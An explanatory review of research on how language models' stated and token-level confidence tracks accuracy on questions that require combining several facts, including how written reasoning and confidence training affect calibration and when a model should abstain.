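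A model that followed the product rule could do even worse. If it has a 95% chance of being right on each hop but combines the facts only half the time, its accuracy falls by 50 points while the product of its confidences falls by only 5, so the ratio is 0.1. The ratio shows whether overconfidence grew because it compares confidence with accuracy, which the product-rule tests by Matta and colleagues do not.

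The ratio can still mislead if it is reported without the raw figures. A model that is 30 points too confident at every length has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio is also mostly noise when accuracy hardly falls, as happened when Claude Opus 4.5 answered Greenblatt's questions with written reasoning.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same number of hops. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, sampling agreement did this about equally well at two, three and four hops, with AUROCs of 0.753, 0.770 and 0.780. But those scores compare answers only within each number of hops, so they don't show whether average confidence fell as hops were added. *LoRU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.38 on four-hop MuSiQue questions for an uncertainty measure averaged over all the tokens in a Qwen model's response,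 which means the measure tended to rate right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones.

### Training on two hops, testing on four

The clearest figures by number of hops come from *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where several copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, share the work. One copy searches Wikipedia for the answer to the first part of a question and passes its answer and evidence to the next copy, which continues from there. Each copy also writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer. The software then calculates a confidence from the probabilities of two special tokens, which mean "high" and "low".

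Fan and colleagues trained one version of the system only to answer correctly. They trained another to make its confidence match its success as well, and to use the confidence it received from the previous copy. Both versions trained on two-hop MuSiQue questions, and the researchers then tested them on longer ones:

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, without confidence training | 43% | 32% | 17% |
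| Accuracy, with confidence training | 49% | 38% | 20% |
| Brier score, without confidence training | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Brier score, with confidence training | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The accuracies are for MuSiQue, but the two-hop Brier scores are averages over MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

A Brier score of 0.67 is very poor. A system that got 17% of answers right and reported 17% confidence every time would score 0.14. It would score 0.67 if it reported about 90% every time. The same calculation gives a constant confidence of 87% at three hops and 92% at two. The scores are what one would expect if confidence had hardly moved while accuracy fell by more than half.

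The paper doesn't report average confidence, and confidence that varied between questions could produce the same scores. But with 17% of answers right and a Brier score of 0.67, average confidence must have been at least 50%, however it varied between questions.

With confidence training, the Brier score stayed low at every length, even though the system had never trained on three or four hops. This is good evidence that a model can learn to lower its confidence on questions longer than those it trained on, but it doesn't show that confidence fell far enough. Reporting 20% for every four-hop question would have scored 0.16, slightly better than the trained system's 0.17. The system's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76, which should have brought its score below 0.16. Some of its confidence values must therefore have been wrong, and with so few right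 answers, they were probably too high.

The trained system's final confidence seems to depend on its confidence in the earlier hop. When Fan and colleagues hid the first copy's confidence from the second copy in the two-hop tests, the final Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.30 and accuracy dropped from 59% to 50%.

These results may not carry over to questions answered from memory. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a model trained with one method had a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA when the prompt contained the relevant passages and 0.31 when it had to rely on memory.

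### Stopping the search too soon

If a model can search, the point at which it stops searching is also some evidence of its confidence. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models chemistry questions of one to four hops. Each model had to search once and could then answer or search again, up to five searches in total.

The paper calls a model "overconfident" if it stopped after fewer searches than the question had hops and its evidence was insufficient. Evidence was insufficient if the searches had covered less than 80% of the hops, or if the retrieved text supported less than 60% of the sentences in the model's interim answers. The models didn't report a probability, so "overconfident" here describes their decision to stop searching.

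On questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, several stopped searching too early more often as the number of hops grew. GPT-5 was the worst, especially at three and four hops, and DeepSeek R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast showed the same tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed stable across all hop counts. GPT-4o instead tended to search again when it already had enough evidence.

Part of this increase comes from the definition. No model can be "overconfident" on a one-hop question, because it has to search at least once. A model that always stopped after two searches could never be labeled overconfident on a two-hop question, but it could be on a three-hop one. Differences between models on questions with the same number of hops are more informative, because the same rule applies to all of them.

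GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differed in which questions they answered after a single search, among those each model had missed when given all the evidence at once. For GPT-5, these questions were a nearly even mix of one, two, three and four hops, and it got about 64% of them right. For Sonnet 4.5, they mostly had one or two hops, and it got about 79% right. The number of hops seems to affect whether Sonnet 4.5 answers after one search, but not whether GPT-5 does.

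A model may stop early to save effort rather than because it is sure. Across all models, answers that followed an "overconfident" stop were still right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for well-timed stops. A model that stopped early and reported 60% confidence would have been well calibrated.

According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Lathkar found that confirming one intermediate fact can make a model give confident wrong answers more often, and that complete evidence then lowers the rate. For example, a model that has just confirmed that Spielberg directed *Jaws* may be more likely to state his birth year confidently without checking it.

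### Longer chains of premises

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, measured token probabilities as the number of reasoning steps grew. They described family trees of imaginary categories, such as "Kitylu", and stated which properties each category passes down to the ones below it. They then added facts one at a time and asked whether a conclusion still held. A fact about a distant ancestor takes more steps to apply than one about a parent.

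In five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 4 31B, the probability of the correct answer fell by 4 to 7 points with each extra step. It didn't change significantly in GPT-5.1 or Qwen3-32B.

Sadhu and colleagues measured the probability that these five models gave to the correct answer, which isn't always the answer the model chose. If the correct answer is "no" and a model gives "yes" 95%, its confidence in its own answer is 95%, but this measure records at most 5%. The average would fall if the models became less sure of their right answers or if they made more mistakes with full confidence, so the fall of 4 to 7 points doesn't show that they became suitably cautious.

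### Comparing whole datasets

One might try to fill the gap by comparing a model's confidence on datasets of composed questions with its confidence on datasets of single facts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives average stated confidence for several datasets after training a model to report it better:

| Dataset | Type of question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
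| MuSiQue | Composed | 39% | 21% |
| HotpotQA | Composed | 53% | 29% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Composed | 70% | 34% |
| TriviaQA | Single-fact | 55% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | Mostly single-fact | 58% | 43% |

The model was least confident on MuSiQue, but its confidence in right answers was highest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions also require combining facts. The datasets differ in subject, wording, difficulty and number of hops, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of adding a hop. Training can also change a model's confidence a lot. Before training, this model's average confidence across all the datasets was about 93% when it was right and 84% when it was wrong.

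### The hard–easy effect

Even if a study of models answering from memory found a ratio of 0.16, the need to combine facts might not be the cause. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard–easy effect. Composed questions are usually harder than their parts, so this effect alone would make overconfidence grow from one hop to two.

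Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in 11 language models. They told each model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real chance, so the researchers could vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same.

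For a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. For a margin of one year, confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. The two versions of the question differed only in the margin. Between them, confidence fell by 46 percentage points and the real chance by 82, so confidence fell 0.56 times as much.

The models varied widely. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fell as fast as accuracy and 1 means that it didn't fall at all. Subtracting that number from 1 gives approximately the fall in confidence divided by the fall in accuracy. This ratio was about 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1 and almost zero for Claude Haiku 3, an older model whose confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the margin. It averaged about 0.83 for the five models marketed as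 reasoning models and 0.27 for the other six.

Michael and colleagues explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a model is usually right 70% of the time, and its confidence reflects only half of any departure from that rate. When its real chance of being right is 95%, it reports 82.5%, and when its real chance is 50%, it reports 60%. Its confidence therefore falls half as much as its accuracy, a ratio of 0.5, on any set of questions, whatever makes them hard.

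Other evidence suggests that models judge difficulty poorly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to how often they solved them.

Models can also be very overconfident about single facts. *MSQA* (2026) tested them on short factual questions about many cultures. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy, like the one in the composed-question example at the start of this section, would therefore not be unusual even on questions that don't require combining facts.

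Still, models may be more overconfident on composed questions than on other questions of equal difficulty, because the difficulty of composed questions is less obvious. An unfamiliar name is a sign that a model may not know a fact. *Jaws* and Steven Spielberg are both famous, so a question that combines them lacks that sign. To test whether this matters, researchers need to separate the effect of combining facts from the effect of difficulty.

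### When confidence falls on easier questions

Confidence can also fall for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Some ask the model to name one person who received a certain award between two given years. A wider range of years includes more winners, which makes the question easier. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

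| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Token-probability confidence, P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |

All three kinds of confidence fell even though accuracy rose by almost 14 points. Sampling agreement fell the most, because answers that name different winners count as disagreement even if they are all right. The drop was 15 points for the 70-billion-weight Llama but only 6 for the 8-billion-weight version, probably because the larger model can name more of the winners.

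Having several correct answers could also distort a test of composed questions. "Who directed *Jaws*?" has one correct answer, but "Name a film by the director of *Jaws*" has dozens. If sampling agreement were 40 points lower on the second question, the model might seem to have lowered its confidence appropriately for the extra hop when it had only named different Spielberg films.

### A fair test

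To separate the effect of combining facts from ordinary difficulty, researchers could compare composed questions with single-fact questions that the same model gets right equally often. Suppose they found these invented results:

| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Ratio of falls from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known single facts | 95% | 97% | |
| Obscure single facts | 50% | 70% | 0.60 |
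| Two well-known facts combined | 50% | 90% | 0.16 |

The model is 20 points too confident about obscure facts and 40 points too confident when it combines well-known ones. The hard–easy effect would account for about half of its overconfidence on composed questions, and something specific to those questions would account for the other 20 points. If average confidence were 90% in both lower rows, there would be no sign of a special problem with combining facts.

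The number of hops would be a worse measure of difficulty. In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models did better on one-hop chemistry questions than on longer ones when the prompt contained the relevant text. Without the text, they did no better on one-hop questions, presumably because some single facts are as hard to recall as a whole chain of facts.

Researchers should choose the matching questions using one set of answers and measure accuracy on another. If they pick obscure facts because a model happened to get half of a few attempts right, some of those facts will be easier or harder than they looked, so accuracy on the second set may differ from 50%.

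The two groups should also have a similar spread of difficulty. A model with 50% accuracy might have an even chance on every question, or it might always get half of them right and always miss the rest. In the second case, it may give the same answer to each question every time, which would make its sampling agreement 100%. Two groups with equal accuracy could therefore have very different sampling agreement for reasons unrelated to the number of hops.

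Researchers should also test each fact many times before counting it as known. Suppose a model always recalls half of the facts and has an even chance of recalling each of the others. If researchers test every fact once and keep those it gets right, a third of the kept facts will be unreliable. On average, the model will recall a kept fact 83% of the time and both facts in a two-fact question 69% of the time, so it would miss 31% of these questions even if it combined facts perfectly. Its confidence might also fall because its recall is unreliable, and researchers could wrongly attribute the drop to its difficulty combining facts. If they required ten correct answers out of ten, an unreliable fact would pass only about once in a thousand tries.

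Both groups should ask for the same kind of answer, such as a year of birth, so that a lucky guess is equally likely. They should also have the same number of correct answers, to avoid the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

Detkov and colleagues' chains of facts already provide much of the material for such a test. Researchers could ask the same models for their confidence after each answer, repeat the checks on single facts, and add obscure single facts for comparison. About 100 usable questions in each group would distinguish a ratio of 0.16 from one of 0.6, because accuracy falls so far when these models have to combine facts from memory.

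## What keeps stated confidence high, and does written reasoning correct it?

Stated confidence stays high partly because models tend to rate highly whatever answer they have given, and because familiar names make them less likely to express doubt. Written reasoning usually narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy on questions that combine facts, but mostly by raising accuracy rather than lowering confidence. If a model writes down the wrong intermediate answer, the rest of its reasoning can make it more confident in a wrong final answer.

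### Where the number comes from

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could assess its answer straight away and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B answering without written reasoning. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for its confidence. The researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a question the model was unsure about into the same place in a question it was sure about. The model's confidence in its answer to the second question dropped, although the question and answer hadn't changed.

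The line break comes before the request, so the model must already have assessed its answer. The same kind of swap worked at the last token before the confidence rating, but only in later layers. The model therefore seems to store an assessment just after answering and retrieve it when asked. The hidden states explained differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities didn't, so the assessment isn't just a copy of those probabilities. It was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.71.

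Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. This check could be weak when a question requires combining facts, because a wrong intermediate step can still lead to a plausible answer. The experiments didn't separate these questions from others, so they don't show whether the check detects a failure to combine the facts.

### Components that raise confidence

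Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the prompt with the right one and asked for the rating again. For example, when a model said that Henry Feilden was an architect, they changed "architect" to "politician".

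They measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones, and selected the cases where this preference fell sharply after the replacement. They then traced the fall to particular connections between components. A set of 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same for three sets of questions.

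In Qwen, putting in another wrong answer, such as "priest", or even an absurd one, "board game", lowered the preference almost as much as putting in the right answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components raise confidence in whatever the model has answered, correct or not.

But a model that believes Feilden was an architect should be less confident in "politician", just as it should be in "priest", so the fall in confidence doesn't prove that the rating misrepresents what the model believes. Zhao and colleagues had also selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were completely different.

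Only three of the top ten components that set Qwen's confidence were also among the top ten that retrieved its answer, which is better evidence of a reporting problem. If the two processes are largely separate, a retrieval failure may have little effect on the confidence rating.

The researchers then altered the ten most important components while the models rated their answers. One method, ablation, replaced each component's output with a fixed average taken from prompts containing the right answer. The other, steering, subtracted part of the average difference between prompts with the wrong answer and prompts with the right one. These are the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

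| | Qwen, calibration error | Qwen, Brier score | Llama, calibration error | Llama, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Ablation | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Steering at half strength | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Both methods reduced overconfidence, although the gains were smaller on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Ablation gave Llama nearly perfect calibration but a slightly worse Brier score than steering, so it probably removed some information about which answers were right. A standard statistical correction to Llama's ratings, with no change to the network, lowered its calibration error further, to 0.008.

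Steering makes the same adjustment for every question, which may not be enough for composed ones. In the earlier example, the model is 97% confident on one-hop questions and 90% confident on two-hop questions, but gets 95% and 50% of them right. Taking 40 points off every rating would lower its confidence to 57% and 50%, which is well calibrated for two-hop questions but 38 points too low for one-hop questions. To fix both, its confidence would have to fall further when it has to join facts, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test for that.

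### Familiar names and suppressed doubt

Recognising a name can also stop a model from saying that it doesn't know something. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's default response to a question is to say it has too little information to answer. When a question names someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal features that represent known entities suppress this default. When the name is unknown, such as "Michael Batkin", the model still declines to answer.

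When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also reports internal signals that track whether a model recognises an entity. Changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about ones it didn't.

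These signals concern individual entities, but a model can get a composed question wrong because it fails to link two facts. Recognising *Jaws* and Spielberg would probably suppress the default refusal even if the model could not link the facts.

Anthropic also traced how Claude names the capital of the state where Dallas is located, which requires combining two facts. Claude first activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected them to Austin being the capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This shows that a wrong intermediate fact can lead to a definite answer instead of a refusal, though the experiment wasn't about confidence.

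Other models may have a different default. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles without letting it reason in writing. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so it *might* be in the blue box but isn't certain to be. Qwen wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

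In this model, certainty seems to be the default, and a small set of features overrides it to express doubt. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. The model was so strongly inclined to answer "5" that the extra doubt hardly changed its ratings. This kind of saturation can hide uncertainty that the model would express in words. However, the rating prompt didn't require the model to answer the puzzle first, so some of the 5s may have meant that it was certain the puzzle had no definite answer.

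Claude's default may differ from Qwen's because one test was about recalling facts and the other about logic. Neither study tested whether difficulty combining two known facts is enough to make a model express doubt.

### How later training affects confidence

After a model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for responses that people rate highly. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF made models' stated confidence even more inflated.

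Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, attribute poor calibration of token probabilities after RLHF to how the training rewards models. A "proper scoring rule" gives a model its best expected score when it reports its true chance of being right, but RLHF rewards don't. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and its answer has a 50% chance of being right. Its expected score is the same whether it reports 50% or 99% confidence. Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, its expected penalty would be 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.49 for reporting 99%.

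Further training can also reduce overconfidence if it rewards calibration, as Fan and colleagues showed on MuSiQue. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-trained models, so they couldn't tell whether that training had created the components that raise confidence. For refusals, at least, training seems to have built on signals the model already had. Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition signals in a model without chat training, and the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version.

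### How written reasoning can help

Written reasoning splits a composed question into single-fact steps and also lets the model write down its doubts. If a model writes "The director was Spielberg, or possibly Lucas", it can take that sentence into account when it rates its confidence in the answer.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested how much this helps. They gave 270 questions on facts and mathematics to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. They could cut off its reasoning completely or make it continue by adding the word "Wait". The model stated its confidence after its answer.

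Reasoning made the model's stated confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, even on factual questions, where it hardly improved the answers. With about 220 output tokens per question instead of 16, accuracy on factual questions rose only from 51% to 53%, but the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

The model was still overconfident. Across all the questions, moderate amounts of reasoning lowered average confidence in wrong answers to about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%.

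Podolak and Verma tested where the confidence came from by giving DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini and having it predict DeepSeek's answer. GPT-4o mini's uncertainty separated DeepSeek's right and wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.85). Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the reasoning text, although GPT-4o mini may also have drawn on its own knowledge of the facts.

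Writing out reasoning seems to add to an existing weak signal of confidence. An AUROC of 0.66 with no reasoning is better than chance, and Kumaran and colleagues found an informative assessment in Gemma right after an immediate answer. Podolak and Verma therefore go too far when they conclude that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to report and has to explore alternatives in writing first.

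Reasoning may also help confidence fall as tasks get harder. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every valid solution to a problem, such as all the ways to schedule a set of courses without conflicts. They compared models that reasoned briefly with models trained to reason at length, and asked each for its confidence after it answered. As the problems became more complex, the models that reasoned briefly found a much smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while those that reasoned at length became less confident.

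Most of the comparisons were between different models, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause. Models also found more of the solutions with longer reasoning, which would have reduced overconfidence even if their confidence had stayed the same. Some models were still far from calibrated despite the improvement. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length, it found only 10% of the timetables and had a calibration error of 77 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 87%.

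### How written reasoning can harm

Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning could make models more confident in wrong answers. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning effort and looked at the questions each model got wrong at every level. Average confidence on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the lowest level to the highest. Mei and colleagues reported this as a rise in calibration error, which equals average confidence when every answer is wrong.

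Looking only at these questions makes the effect of reasoning seem worse than it was overall, because accuracy couldn't, by definition, improve on them and any increase in confidence would count as harm. Across all questions, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, where accuracy hardly improved, calibration got worse.

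StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, was the dataset closest to composed questions. Extra reasoning changed neither accuracy nor calibration much on it. But even the lowest reasoning setting allowed some reasoning, so this result doesn't show how reasoning compares with answering immediately.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of overconfidence. The study found that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often settle on an answer in their reasoning before formally giving it. The final answer is then easy to predict from the text above it, so its tokens get a high probability whether or not the answer is right.

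The same thing could happen on a composed question. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that Spielberg directed *Jaws* and a 40% chance that Lucas did. It is also 98% sure that Lucas was born in 1944.

1. Before any reasoning, the model's confidence in 1944 should be about 39%, or 40% × 98%.
2. The model starts to reason and happens to write "The director of *Jaws* is George Lucas."
3. It then recalls when Lucas was born. With his name in the text, the probability of 1944 is 98%.
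4. It writes "Lucas was born in 1944, so the answer is 1944." When it then gives its final answer, it only has to repeat the year, and the probability is close to 100%.

Writing Lucas's name added no evidence about who directed *Jaws*. But the model then treated the name as settled, so its 60% doubt about Lucas dropped out of the calculation. The final probability measures how well 1944 follows from the reasoning, while the user needs to know how likely 1944 is to be correct.

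Welch and colleagues tested their explanation by hiding every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning and then measuring the answer's probability again. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On questions that require outside knowledge about an image, the score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Hiding the answer raised the score to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

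This fix would probably work less well on composed questions. Hiding "1944" in the example would leave the bridge, "George Lucas", in the text, and the model would still be 98% sure of the year, so the researchers would have to hide both.

Sampling agreement avoids much of the problem if the model reasons afresh each time. In 16 runs, the model in the example would choose Lucas about six times and Spielberg about ten, so its doubt would show up as disagreement between the answers. The results from Welch and colleagues on visual mathematics problems show how much the measure matters. The table uses the same ranking score for Qwen3-VL-8B:

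| Measure of confidence | No written reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The model's accuracy rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% when prompted to reason and 80% in the version trained to reason, but its token probabilities became almost useless for finding mistakes. Sampling agreement improved here, but reasoning didn't always help it. On identifying cat and dog breeds, the score for sampling agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when the model was prompted to reason.

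### Rereading the reasoning

A model may judge its reasoning more critically when reviewing it as a separate task. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for its confidence in the original answer. In one example, the original model guessed, with 75% confidence, that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. When asked to find flaws, the fresh copy noted that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses, and lowered the confidence to 20%.

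This kind of review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Asking for flaws usually improved calibration, while a neutral request to reconsider made it slightly worse on average.

A second reading is most likely to help if the reasoning reveals a weakness, as it did with Serra. "The director of *Jaws* is George Lucas" contains no sign of doubt, so the second copy would have to recognise the factual error without such a clue.

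### Phrases and length

The wording of the reasoning can also affect confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that predicted the probability a model gave to its chosen answer on multiple-choice questions. In one version of DeepSeek R1, for example, "options hmm" was associated with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower. Most phrases strongly linked to confidence had little connection with accuracy.

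To test whether the phrases caused the overconfidence, the researchers told seven models to avoid the five phrases that raised confidence most. Calibration error fell in six models and stayed the same in the seventh. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered calibration error in five of the seven, which is hard to explain if the phrases caused the overconfidence. The extra instructions may have changed the models' reasoning in other ways. In a more direct test, the researchers made the phrases less likely without changing the prompt. This also reduced calibration error in several models, usually with little effect on accuracy. Superficial wording therefore probably influences confidence, but the size of its effect is unclear.

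Ozaki and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning did not affect confidence, but Welch and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both found lower confidence after longer reasoning. These results may differ because models tend to write more when a problem is difficult, so length can be a sign of difficulty without causing doubt. Podolak and Verma controlled the length, so their experiment is better evidence that more reasoning can change confidence.

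### When does reasoning correct overconfidence?

These studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Welch and colleagues found their clearest evidence of harm in the probability of the answer's tokens. When they asked the model whether its answer was correct, the probability of "yes" didn't rise systematically with reasoning. Although they didn't test stated confidence, their explanation may also account for the rise in stated confidence that Mei and colleagues found.

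When the model states its confidence also matters. Podolak and Verma, Guan and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues all collected stated confidence after the model had reasoned. The model can then use any doubts in its written reasoning, but it may also treat a wrong bridge as correct. Confidence given before the reasoning can't depend on which bridge the model later writes down.

Whether accuracy rises probably matters most for composed questions. The table compares two invented cases. In both, the model correctly joins the facts half the time when it answers immediately and every time when it reasons in writing. After reasoning, it treats its intermediate answer as certain and reports only its confidence in the second fact.

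| | Both facts well known | Doubtful bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right bridge | 99% | 60% |
| Chance of the right second fact, given the bridge | 99% | 98% |
| Accuracy when answering immediately | 49% | 29% |
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 98% | 59% |
| Confidence after written reasoning | 99% | 98% |

When both facts are well known, written reasoning almost eliminates overconfidence, even though the model's stated confidence doesn't account for uncertainty about the bridge. This is because the chance of a mistake at the bridge was only 1%, and with written reasoning the model no longer fails to combine the facts. When the bridge is doubtful, reasoning doubles accuracy but still leaves the model's confidence 39 points too high.

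Researchers could test this by asking the same two-hop questions with and without written reasoning, recording the bridge the model writes, and comparing the model's stated confidence when that bridge is right and when it is wrong. Matta and colleagues found a smaller deviation from the product rule with a step-by-step prompt. This is the closest existing result, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

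## What would a model need in order to abstain at the right times?

A model should answer when its chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk of a mistake, and abstain otherwise. When a question requires combining facts, the model's confidence must therefore fall as far as its accuracy does. A model that also knows why it is likely to be wrong can look up a fact it lacks, or reason in writing to help it combine facts it already has. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly with questions that lack necessary information. Nobody seems to have tested whether models abstain when they know every fact but can't combine them.

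### When is an answer worth the risk?

Most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They suggested telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

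p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a test has 100 one-hop questions, of which a model can get 95 right, and 100 three-hop questions, of which it can get 40 right. If the model answers all the one-hop questions, it earns 95 points and loses 15 for the 5 wrong answers, for a total of +80. If it answers all the three-hop questions, it earns 40 points and loses 180 for the 60 wrong answers, for a total of −140.

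| What the model does | One-hop | Three-hop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95% confidence on everything and always answers | +80 | −140 | −60 |
| States 95% on one-hop and 40% on three-hop questions | +80 | 0 | +80 |
| Also identifies 30 three-hop questions that it gets right 90% of the time | +80 | +18 | +98 |

The first model would have scored higher by abstaining on the whole test. The second has no more factual knowledge but gains 140 points just by lowering its confidence on longer questions. The third gains a little more because its confidence also distinguishes the easier three-hop questions from the harder ones.

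The right choice also depends on the penalty for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.3, a wrong answer loses only about 0.43 points, so answering all the three-hop questions would earn about 14 points. A fixed rule such as "never answer three-hop questions" would therefore be wrong for some users.

The first model would still answer every question and score −60 if it followed the product rule. If it is 95% sure of each fact, the product for three facts is 86%, which is above the 75% threshold. The product doesn't fall below 75% until the sixth hop. The model also needs an estimate of how often it combines facts correctly.

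### Why the cause of the doubt matters

Besides answering or abstaining, a model can often give part of the answer, reason further or look something up. A single confidence figure isn't enough to choose among these options. In each of the invented cases below, a model has about a 40% chance of giving the right birth year for a film's director, but for a different reason.

| Problem | First fact | Second fact, given the first | Joining | Useful next step |
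|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the director | 42% | 95% | 100% | Look up the director |
| Doesn't know the birth year | 95% | 42% | 100% | Name the director and look up the year, or leave it out |
| Can't join the facts | 95% | 95% | 44% | Reason in writing |

In the last case, written reasoning could raise the model's chance of being right to about 90%, which is worth 0.6 points per question at a threshold of 0.75. In the first case it would not help, because the model would only write down its doubtful guess about the director.

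Looking something up is worthwhile if the expected gain is worth more than the time and money it takes. Suppose a search finds the director half the time, finding the director raises the model's chance of being right to 95%, and the model abstains whenever the search fails. An answer at 95% is worth 0.8 points, so the search is worth 0.4 points on average. If the time and money it takes are worth more than that, the model should abstain without searching.

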